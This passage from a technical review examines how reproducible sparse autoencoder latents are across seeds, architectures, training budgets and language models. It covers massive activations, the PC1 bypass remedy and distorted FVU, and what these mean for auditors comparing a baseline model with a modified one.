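At an L0 near 60, ReLU SAEs are the most stable and reconstruct worst, which the researchers describe as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. But poorer reconstruction can't fully explain the greater stability, because the table shows that architectures differ in stability even at nearly equal explained variance. ReLU at an L0 of 91 explains about as much variance as TopK at an L0 of 32, yet 76% of its latents are stable, compared with 62% for TopK. JumpReLU at an L0 of 93 and TopK at an L0 of 80 both explain 90.2% of the variance, but 60% of JumpReLU's latents are stable, compared with 50% of TopK's. Shrinkage also lowers a ReLU SAE's explained variance without changing its decoder directions, so the table probably makes its dictionary look worse than it is.

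The cause of TopK's instability is uncertain. Paulo and Belrose point out that the TopK function is discontinuous, which may create more local optima in training. But JumpReLU is also discontinuous, and it is more stable at most values of L0. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute the instability to the hard limit on the number of active latents, because TopK and BatchTopK score almost identically even though TopK applies the limit to each token and BatchTopK applies it to each batch. They suggest that the L1-style penalty in their version of JumpReLU helps its stability.

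The recipe can thus change how many false differences an audit produces. In the main TopK experiment, a latent had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. An auditor who compared two identical models with this recipe would find about 4,100 of the 16,384 latents unmatched. Delisle and Tan found a sharing rate of only 46.5% on GPT-2 with the same architecture and threshold and a similar L0, so an auditor has to measure the noise level with her own recipe instead of taking it from a published study.

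### What an unmatched latent can mean

Unstable latents differ from stable ones in ways that make them less important on average. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy on 100 examples.

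The researchers measured importance by setting groups of latents to zero. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for the difference in how often the two groups fire. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Delisle and Tan's most important TopK latents on GPT-2 are an exception to this pattern. They rarely had a match, possibly because of a dominant direction in the activations.

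Individual unstable latents differ between seeds, but as a group they occupy a similar part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions along which the unstable latents of one SAE vary, and these directions described the unstable latents of another SAE almost as well.

A small example illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that one SAE has three latents with orthogonal directions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, each of length one, and that another SAE has a latent with the direction

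$$v = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + u_3}{\sqrt{3}}$$

The direction $v$ has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with each of the three latents in the first SAE, so it has no match at a threshold of 0.7. But the first SAE can represent $v$ exactly by combining those three latents. An auditor who treated $v$ as model-specific would be wrong, because the two SAEs only divide the same space differently.

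Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations in 32 dimensions. Of the 100 known features, 80 had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the unrestricted features almost every time. Latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs found the plane itself. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it explains all the unstable latents in GPT-2.

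For an auditor, it isn't enough to check that an unmatched latent lies in the part of space that the other SAE's unstable latents occupy. That part is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors spreads over, is about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. If $U$ is a matrix whose columns are $r$ orthogonal directions of length one, then the share of a random direction $d$ that lies in their span is on average

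$$\mathbb{E}\,\|U^\top d\|^2 = \frac{r}{768}$$

With $r = 460$, this is 0.6, so a latent unrelated to the other SAE would appear to lie mostly within the shared region. A better test is whether a few of the other SAE's latents can reproduce that latent's direction.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained TopK SAEs with six seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M and wrote each decoder direction from one seed as a combination of a few directions from another. A single direction was enough for only 20% of them. Li then tried to rebuild one seed's attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each latent at one layer affects each latent at the next, from another seed's graph. On a scale where 1 is perfect and an empty graph scores 0, one-to-one matching scored 0.22 and sparse combinations scored 0.57. Matching latents one to one therefore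 makes two seeds look more different than they are.

The activation rule hides some of the remaining similarity. On the latents active in the first SAE, sparse combinations of the second SAE's latents scored 0.85 when Li allowed all of them, but 0.47 when he allowed only the active ones. Adding back the tenth of the inactive latents closest to the TopK cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. An auditor who matches latents by their activations can therefore miss a latent's partner because the partner often falls just short of the cutoff. Comparing pre-activations as well would reveal such cases.

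Li also trained two SAEs with the same initial weights but a different order of training data. Restricting their graphs to active latents lowered the score by 0.34, almost as much as the 0.38 for different seeds. The order of the data can apparently matter about as much as the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose kept the order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their figures may understate how much two independent training runs differ.

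### The effect of more training tokens

Longer training makes SAEs agree more, but with diminishing returns. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with their main TopK recipe on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell quickly at first and then levelled off, dropping only from 9.8% at 1 billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion. The share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly.

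Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that the benefit of training depends on $k$. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and three seeds on Pythia-70M and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other SAEs. After 1 billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at a $k$ of 64 and 56% at a $k$ of 128, but only 3% at a $k$ of 256. At the highest $k$, 69% of latents were dead, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so a $k$ of 256 allows one active latent for every two dimensions. With so many latents active on each token, many different dictionaries can probably reconstruct the activations equally well, so SAEs trained from different seeds may not converge on the same one.

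An SAE can reconstruct well long before its dictionary has settled. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE that had trained on 500 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule:

| Training tokens | ReLU latents that match the reference | BatchTopK latents that match the reference |
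|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

By 25 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference's did. An auditor who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would therefore have a dictionary that was still changing. If she compared a BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, about 71% of the latents would fail this matching rule, even if both SAEs were trained on the same model.

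Despite the low figures, most early latents seem to have been moving towards a recognisable later counterpart, but were still too far from it to pass the threshold. For BatchTopK at 5 million tokens, encoder and decoder matching chose the same partner for 67% of latents, and the average cosine between matched decoder directions was 0.45.

These figures may overstate how well independently trained SAEs would match. Ghosh and colleagues list three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. The gap between ReLU and BatchTopK may also reflect differences in sparsity as well as architecture. The BatchTopK SAEs had a $k$ of 80 or 160, while the ReLU SAEs with the weakest penalties had an L0 of roughly 900 to 1,400.

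An auditor should therefore give both SAEs the same token budget and train them until the sharing rate between seeds stops rising. A stable reconstruction error alone doesn't show that training has finished.

### Predicting stability from a single SAE

Training many seeds is expensive, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from one trained SAE which latents would recur. They used six measurements: how often a latent fires, how strongly it fires, how much its removal increases the reconstruction error, its encoder norm, its encoder bias and its "neighbor crowding". The last is the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary:

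$$c_i = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j \in N_{10}(i)} \langle d_i, d_j \rangle$$

The researchers judged predictors by AUROC, the probability that a random stable latent scores higher than a random unstable one, where chance is 0.5. At $k = 64$, firing frequency alone scored 0.61, crowding alone 0.82 and all six measurements together 0.87. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur, although the researchers had expected crowding to leave more freedom to divide the space differently.

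A latent in a crowded region could easily pass a cosine threshold by matching the wrong neighbour, so Lim and colleagues tested the matches by comparing activations. Stable latents and their best matches fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. The best matches therefore seem to be the same latents. This doesn't conflict with the finding about shared subspaces, because that finding concerns latents that have no match.

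In an audit, such a predictor could help decide which unmatched latents to examine first. If a latent looks likely to recur but has no match in the other model's SAE, seed noise is a less likely explanation for the mismatch. The auditor would still need to train SAEs from several seeds on one model to build the predictor. A predictor trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as predictors trained on those models did. On GPT-2 it scored 0.77 after the researchers rescaled the measurements for that model, but 0.41 without rescaling, which is worse than guessing. It also transferred poorly from SAEs trained on 50 million tokens to SAEs trained on 1 billion, scoring at most 0.70.

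The predictor may also be least reliable for the latents that auditors care about most. A feature that narrow fine-tuning has just added could have few close neighbours, so the predictor might misclassify it as noise. Lim and colleagues tested only TopK SAEs, and none of their experiments involved fine-tuning.

### Agreement between architectures

Two architectures, such as ReLU and TopK SAEs, could each find nearly the same latents with every seed and still find different latents from each other. Gerasimov and colleagues' table and Paulo and Belrose's comparison don't measure this, because both match SAEs only with others of the same architecture.

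A direct test would train several seeds of each architecture on one model, at the same width and L0, and match latents both within and between architectures. If $S_{AA}$ and $S_{BB}$ are the average sharing rates within architectures A and B, and $S_{AB}$ is the average rate between them in both directions, then the extra disagreement due to architecture is

$$G = \frac{S_{AA} + S_{BB}}{2} - S_{AB}$$

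Suppose the rates within the two architectures are 0.90 and 0.74, which average 0.82. The published stability figures are compatible with a rate between the architectures of either 0.80 or 0.40. At 0.80, switching architecture adds almost nothing to seed noise. At 0.40, the two architectures find largely different latents, and an auditor who used a different one for each model would report hundreds or thousands of false differences.

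Latents that respond to a single word provide less direct evidence. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* because researchers can match them across SAEs by word, without a similarity threshold. They removed one latent's contribution at a time from the model's activations and measured the change in the model's score for the word. They also read predictions directly from the altered layer and measured "recovery", the percentage of latents whose word kept roughly its previous rank among the possible next words. High recovery suggests that other parts of the activation carry the same information.

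For two Gemma models, they tested both the JumpReLU SAEs from *Gemma Scope* and a separate set of BatchTopK SAEs:

| Model | SAEs | Layers where removal significantly lowered the word's score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | *Gemma Scope* | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | *Gemma Scope* | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |

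An auditor who used only *Gemma Scope* would conclude that single-word features are much more redundant in Gemma 3 1B than in Gemma 2 2B, but with the BatchTopK SAEs she would find almost no difference in recovery.

Cho and colleagues emphasize a third collection more, LlamaScope, whose latents had 96–98% recovery. But in their tests at every layer, they applied it only to Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. These results can't be used to separate the SAEs' influence from the models', and an auditor faces the same problem.

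The study also examined whether the activation function explains the differences. For 627 pairs of latents matched by word on the two Gemma models, removing the BatchTopK latent tended to affect the word's rank slightly more than removing the *Gemma Scope* one. In a smaller comparison of 142 latents at one layer, where only the activation function differed, JumpReLU latents had a larger effect than TopK latents. The researchers conclude that other parts of the recipe, such as the training data or width, must also matter. That is plausible, but the two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the smaller comparison used TopK instead of BatchTopK and covered only one layer.

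Some measurements depend less on the architecture. Cho and colleagues counted single-word latents in eight kinds of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a share between 0.92% and 0.99% in all of them. An auditor comparing that share between two models would have little reason to worry about which architecture she used, at least at a layer like this one.

### Whether the latents are right

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers test SAEs against concepts that they already know. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison of seven architectures, the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best were absorption, sparse probing and three tests of whether an SAE keeps separate concepts apart:

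| Test | What the researchers do | What a good SAE allows |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | transfer some latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris" | the model places Paris in Japan but still expects Parisians to speak French |
| Spurious Correlation Removal | remove latents for gender from a classifier of professions that has learned to rely on gender | the classifier becomes more accurate about professions |
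| Targeted Probe Perturbation | remove the latents for one class | classifiers for the other classes keep working |

The advantage was clearest at an L0 between 40 and 200 and grew with dictionary width. Karvonen and colleagues also found that many of their measures correlate strongly with sparsity. They advise testing each architecture at several values of L0, because an effect of sparsity can look like an effect of architecture in a single comparison.

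The results for absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL are more reliable, given Chanin's doubts about the other two measures. Absorption matters for audits because it stops general latents from firing on some examples of their concept. If an auditor used a Matryoshka SAE on the baseline and a TopK SAE on the modified model, the modification might seem to have created such gaps when they came only from the change in SAE architecture.

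Agreement across seeds is a poor substitute for such tests. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many TopK SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its scores on known concepts were also similar:

| Measure | Ordinary TopK SAE | SAE built from recurring latents |
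|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Choosing much more reproducible latents improved two scores slightly and lowered the other two.

Latents that recur across seeds can still be wrong. When L0 is too low, an SAE merges features that tend to occur together. The mixture depends only on how often the features coincide, which doesn't change with the seed, so SAEs with different seeds should all learn it. In the stability table, TopK's stable share was highest at the lowest $k$. An auditor who chose L0 to maximise agreement between seeds could therefore end up with latents that recur because every SAE mixes the same features.

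## Whether one recipe acts alike on two different models

A shared recipe is fair only if it affects both models equally. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs of five architectures on eight language models and found that a recipe's effect differs between models for the latents that most influence a model's predictions. They attribute this difference to massive activations, which dominate some models much more than others.

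### Massive activations and the first principal component

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. They occur on only a few tokens, often including the first token of a text, and are closely connected with attention sinks. An attention head's weights over the current and earlier tokens must add up to 1, so when none of those tokens is relevant, the weight often goes to the first token, which acts as a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that massive activations keep the representations of the tokens they occur on almost constant across layers, so these activations work like extra model parameters.

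Although few tokens have them, massive activations can account for nearly all of the variance. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction $v_1$, of length one, along which the activations vary most. Its share of the variance is

$$w_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_1 \cdot (x - \bar{x}))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, $w_1$ ranges from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Models acquire this dominant direction during training. In Pythia-160M, $w_1$ is 5% at the embeddings and about 93% a few layers later, but in untrained copies of the model it stays near 5% at every layer.

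### Many ways to build one direction

Suppose that a token's activation is $a v_1$, with no other features present. An SAE can reconstruct it with one latent that points along $v_1$ and has an activation of $a$. It can also use two latents that each point partly in another direction $u$, perpendicular to $v_1$:

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v_1 - \sin\theta\, u$$

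If both latents have an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their $u$ components cancel and the sum is exactly $a v_1$. An SAE trained from another seed could use a different perpendicular direction $u'$ and reconstruct the token equally well. With $\cos\theta = 1/4$, the two kinds of solution compare as follows:

| | One aligned latent | Two partly aligned latents |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | $a$ | $2a$ and $2a$ |
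| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalty | $\lambda a$ | $4\lambda a$ |
| Squared error after removing one latent | $a^2$ | $4a^2$ |
| Cosine with the counterpart in another SAE | 1 | 0.06 |

TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate, so its loss is zero in both columns and the random seed can determine which solution training reaches. An L1 penalty favours the aligned latent because partly aligned latents need larger activations to produce the same output.

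The example also shows why partly aligned latents can appear so important. Removing one of them leaves the other's $u$ component uncancelled, which does four times as much damage as removing both. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles and found between 38 and 106 of them in each model's TopK SAE, or about 1% of the live latents. At most 2.6% of the tiles recurred with another seed.

To test whether broken cancellation causes the damage, they took the 50 most important latents in each SAE and removed only the part of each latent's contribution perpendicular to PC1. In four of the models where PC1 dominates, this reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole contribution. The algebra proves only that TopK allows many solutions for an isolated direction, but this experiment suggests that trained SAEs do contain latents that cancel in this way.

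### Five architectures on eight models

For the comparison of architectures, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on 5 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each SAE had four times as many latents as its model has dimensions, and an L0 near 64. The table shows what percentage of the 50 most important latents had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in an SAE trained from another seed:

| Model | $w_1$ | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
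|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |
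| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |

(The JumpReLU SAEs used thresholds that the researchers recalculated periodically instead of training them.)

Like the gap between GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, the gap between GPT-2 and Pythia-160M depends on the architecture. It is at most 4 percentage points under TopK and ReLU, but 76 points under gated.

Differences in sparsity don't explain the contrast between TopK and ReLU. The ReLU SAEs in this table had L0s between 49 and 74, so Delisle and Tan repeated the comparison with L0s close to 60 and the same five seeds for every architecture. GPT-2 then scored 5.8% with TopK and 99.1% with ReLU, while Gemma-2-9B scored 83.7% with TopK and 94.6% with ReLU.

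The choice of $\lambda$ can also affect results within one architecture. For gated SAEs on Pythia-6.9B, raising $\lambda$ from 7 to 8 lowered L0 from about 70 to 58 and raised the sharing rate of the top 50 from 15% to 77%. An auditor comparing two models with gated SAEs could therefore find a large difference that came from a slight mismatch in $\lambda$.

A high $w_1$ is a useful warning sign of a low sharing rate, but it doesn't guarantee one. Across ten models, the correlation between $w_1$ and the top 50's sharing rate under TopK was −0.93. But Llama-3.1-8B has nearly the same $w_1$ as GPT-2 and a sharing rate ten times as high. Delisle and Tan attribute the difference to Llama's massive activations, which occur almost entirely on the marker that opens each text. Its tiles therefore fire almost only there and take up less of the importance ranking.

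How importance is measured also affects the result. The table ranks latents by how much the model's predictions worsen when a latent's activation is set to zero. When the researchers instead replaced each nonzero activation with another of the same latent's nonzero values, GPT-2's sharing rate under TopK was 83%, but Pythia-1.4B's was still only 27.5%. Changing the measure therefore removes the problem in some models but not in others.

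### Adding a penalty on activation size

ReLU and TopK SAEs differ in several ways, so the table alone can't show that the L1 penalty makes the important latents reproducible. Delisle and Tan therefore added a penalty of $\beta\|h\|_1$ to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and left the other settings unchanged:

| $\beta$ | Top 50 shared | All latents shared | L0 | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.00 | 0.1394 |
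| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 63.97 | 0.1389 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.80 | 0.1387 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.47 | 0.1387 |

The penalty raised the sharing rate of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. An auditor who compared two SAEs only on L0 and reconstruction error would not notice this difference.

The penalty raised the number of partly aligned latents from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The two-latent example would suggest a simpler solution, in which one aligned latent replaces the tiles. But the penalty did make the SAEs more consistent across seeds, with 72% of the partly aligned latents recurring, compared with 3% before.

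The initial weights matter too. Starting one TopK latent along PC1, without adding a penalty, raised the top 50's sharing rate on GPT-2 from 5.5% to 68%. But it also worsened reconstruction outside PC1, raising the FVU there from 0.149 to 0.165.

The same $\beta$ also affected the two models differently. At 0.1, the sharing rate was 52% on GPT-2 and 94% on Pythia-1.4B. An auditor who added this penalty to both SAEs could therefore introduce a new interaction between model and recipe if she chose a value that was strong enough for only one model.

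### How a dominant direction distorts FVU

The reconstruction error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. Each part contributes to FVU in proportion to its share of the variance:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\, \mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\, \mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

Trained SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, it contributed less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term is close to zero and

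$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}}{\mathrm{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

On held-out text, this approximation was accurate to within 0.2%. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | $w_1$ | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

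By total FVU, Qwen's SAE seems 180 times as accurate as Gemma's, but its FVU outside PC1 is about 50% higher.

This undermines equal FVU as a target for separate tuning. Suppose that $w_1$ is 97% in the baseline and 4% in the modified model, and that the auditor tunes both SAEs to an FVU of 0.0045. The baseline's SAE can leave 15% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, but the modified model's SAE can leave only 0.5%. Matching the FVU outside PC1 would avoid this imbalance.

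Giving both SAEs the same L0 may also leave Qwen's with fewer latents free to represent everything other than PC1. In the TopK SAEs, about 27 of the 64 latents active on an ordinary token in Qwen were at least slightly aligned with PC1 (a squared cosine of 0.01 or more), compared with only about 3 in GPT-2.

### Removing the component before training

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call PC1 bypass, has three steps. They compute $v_1$ from the model's activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what remains:

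$$x_{\mathrm{rest}} = (x - \bar{x}) - \big(v_1 \cdot (x - \bar{x})\big)\, v_1$$

When they insert the SAE's reconstructions into the language model, they add the removed component and the mean back. Bypass raised sharing among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the models where it had been unusually low. It also lowered the FVU outside PC1 by 33.9% on Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% on the other models. Bypass needs one extra number per token to store the PC1 component, but most of the improvement remained when they reduced $k$ from 64 to 63 to compensate.

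To see how much of the interaction bypass removes, one can subtract GPT-2's sharing rate from Gemma-2-9B's under each architecture and compare the two gaps. The calculation below uses the repeated runs with similar L0s, in percentage points:

| Latents compared | PC1 | Gap under TopK | Gap under ReLU | Difference between the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | kept | +77.9 | −4.5 | 82.4 |
| Top 50 | removed | +13.1 | −4.0 | 17.1 |
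| All | kept | +11.6 | −1.0 | 12.6 |
| All | removed | +16.7 | −7.3 | 24.0 |

If the choice of architecture affected both models equally, the last column would contain zeros. Bypass removes most of the interaction among the top 50, but across the whole dictionary the interaction is larger after bypass than before, so PC1 can't be the only cause of the interaction.

The latents that rank highest after bypass also seem more useful in some models. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from each SAE's top 50 and changed their activations to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". With bypass, the success rate rose from 0% to 7% on GPT-2 and from 0% to 37.5% on Pythia-1.4B, but only to 2% on Qwen. Automatic descriptions of the top latents became more accurate on GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but less accurate on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy at detecting known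 concepts changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

Bypass also removes a component that the language model needs to predict text well. Replacing Qwen's PC1 component with its average value raised the prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4. If a modification changes this component, the change won't appear in SAEs trained with bypass. An auditor who uses bypass should therefore compare $w_1$ separately, and also $v_1$ if the two models share an activation space.

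For existing SAEs, the auditor can exclude from the importance ranking any latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes at most 4% of the live latents, and the new top 50 had sharing rates of 77.5–96%. The exclusion requires no retraining but doesn't improve the reconstruction.

Another simple option is to exclude the first token of each text, but this works only for some models:

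| Model | $w_1$ on all tokens | $w_1$ without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Removing the start-of-text marker also affects the two models differently. Without it, $w_1$ falls from 77% to 9% in Gemma-2-2B but rises slightly to 98% in Llama-3.1-8B. Processing the text the same way for both models can therefore remove the dominant direction from one and leave it in the other.

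Filtering out the longest activation vectors adapts better to each model, but the auditor then has to apply the same filter when evaluating the SAEs. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) trained TopK SAEs for seven Qwen models with such a filter, which removed activations most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Delisle and Tan tested the layer 7 SAE from one of the Qwen3-8B sets and measured an FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, which is worse than always returning the mean. Excluding the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors reduced the FVU to 0.24.

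### Audits of models without massive activations

Some modifications to a transformer remove massive activations or make them much smaller. One example is gated attention, which multiplies each attention head's output $Y$ by values between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's representation $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $W_\theta$ contains learned weights. When no token is relevant, a head can now reduce its output directly, so it has less need to send attention to the first token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with and without these gates. The gates reduced the first token's average share of attention across layers from 46.7% to 4.8%.

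According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the mean largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94 in the same experiments. When all heads shared one gate, the activations also shrank, but 30.1% of attention still went to the first token. An auditor therefore can't infer the size of massive activations from attention sinks alone. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the first token comes to dominate the representations of ungated models during training, and that gates greatly weaken this effect.

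Suppose an auditor uses the same TopK recipe to compare a gated model with an ungated baseline. The important latents might recur across seeds much more often in the gated model, and she could conclude that gates make a model's important features more stable. With ReLU SAEs, she might find almost no difference. She might also report that most of the baseline's important latents are missing from the gated model, although most of them would also be missing from a second SAE trained on the baseline.

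This is an inference from Delisle and Tan's results, because they compared seeds within each model and did not match latents between models. Their comparison of layers in Pythia-1.4B gives it some support. With the same TopK recipe, the top 50's sharing rate was 8% at layer 12, where $w_1$ is 93%, and 96% at the final layer, where $w_1$ is 11%. But layers differ in other ways besides $w_1$. The result might also change if the auditor matched latents by their activations, as she would need to do for models trained separately. Tiles from different seeds could have well-correlated activations despite having different directions, because many of them fire on the same few tokens.

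No published study seems to have trained SAEs with one recipe on matched gated and ungated language models. The closest experiment is Delisle and Tan's test of DINOv2, an image model that stores massive activations in patches of background. Register tokens give such a model a separate place to store them. The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with the same settings and three seeds on several versions:

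| Version | $w_1$ | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Latents shared | Median best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 | 28.8% | 0.40 |
| No registers, SAE with PC1 bypass | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.333 | 16.6% | 0.42 |
| Register added after training | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 | 13.8% | 0.47 |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 | 15.9% | 0.48 |

FVU is distorted, as predicted. The error outside PC1 is only 28% higher for the model trained with registers, but an auditor would conclude from FVU that its activations are 33 times as hard to reconstruct.

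The results on reproducibility are less clear. In the versions with registers, fewer latents across the whole dictionary recurred at a threshold of 0.7, but the median best match was closer, so the direction of the difference depends on the measure. Bypass had a similar effect without changing the model, which suggests that losing the dominant direction explains much of the fall in the sharing rate.

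The experiment doesn't settle the question about language models. It gives no sharing rate for the 50 most important latents and includes no ReLU SAEs for comparison. The SAEs also trained on patches from only 512 images, which may partly explain why so few latents recurred in any version.

Training one dictionary on both models doesn't solve the problem either. Delisle and Tan trained TopK crosscoders on pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B. In one setup, the second side was a copy of the first with its PC1 component doubled. Only 3.7% of the 50 most important latents recurred across seeds, compared with 83% after bypass. When the two sides were identical, the rates were 2.7% without bypass and 91.3% with it. Normalising each side separately didn't help.

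### Other properties of the models

The interaction that remains after bypass must have other causes, and one candidate is SAE width. GPT-2's had 3,072 latents and Gemma-2-9B's had 14,336, but both trained on the same number of tokens, so each of Gemma's latents had fewer examples to learn from. This cause would not apply to a base model and its fine-tuned version if both SAEs had the same width.

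Two layers of Pythia-1.4B are evidence of another cause. Layers 3 and 12 have almost the same $w_1$, and their SAEs had the same width and sparsity, but the sharing rate over the whole dictionary was 30% at layer 3 and 63% at layer 12. With bypass, the rates were 23% and 62%. Some property other than PC1 must make the same recipe less reproducible at layer 3, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

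The effective rank of the activations could matter because it affects how many different dictionaries can reconstruct them equally well. The evidence on dominant directions beyond the first comes from only one model, Pythia-160M. Removing PC1 raised the top 50's sharing rate from 4% to 86%. Removing between 2 and 50 components gave rates between 74% and 90% with no clear trend, so the leading components after PC1 seem to have little effect on the sharing rate.

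The same recipe could also act differently on two models if features occur more often in one than in the other. Latents that rarely fire recur less often across seeds, so a model with more rare features might appear less reproducible under any recipe. But no published experiment seems to vary feature frequency between two models while keeping the recipe fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

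## Separating a model difference from a recipe difference

An auditor can't completely remove the interaction between model and recipe, because some of its causes are unknown, but she can measure it by comparing the two models under more than one recipe, with several seeds for each. If the difference between the models is about the same under every recipe, and larger than the difference between two SAEs trained on the same model, the recipe probably doesn't explain it.

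### Consistency as a requirement

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2025) argues that researchers should report how well a dictionary recurs in other training runs as routinely as they report reconstruction error. If a latent disappears when the seed changes, nobody can replicate a finding about it, and researchers have to start interpreting latents again with every new SAE. Steering a model with a latent also assumes that the latent is more than an accident of one run.

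They measure consistency by finding the one-to-one matching $\pi$ between two dictionaries of $n$ latents that gives the highest average cosine:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\langle d_i, d'_{\pi(i)} \rangle\big|$$

(The absolute value treats opposite directions as a perfect match. An auditor should drop it, because latents with non-negative activations and opposite directions represent different things.)

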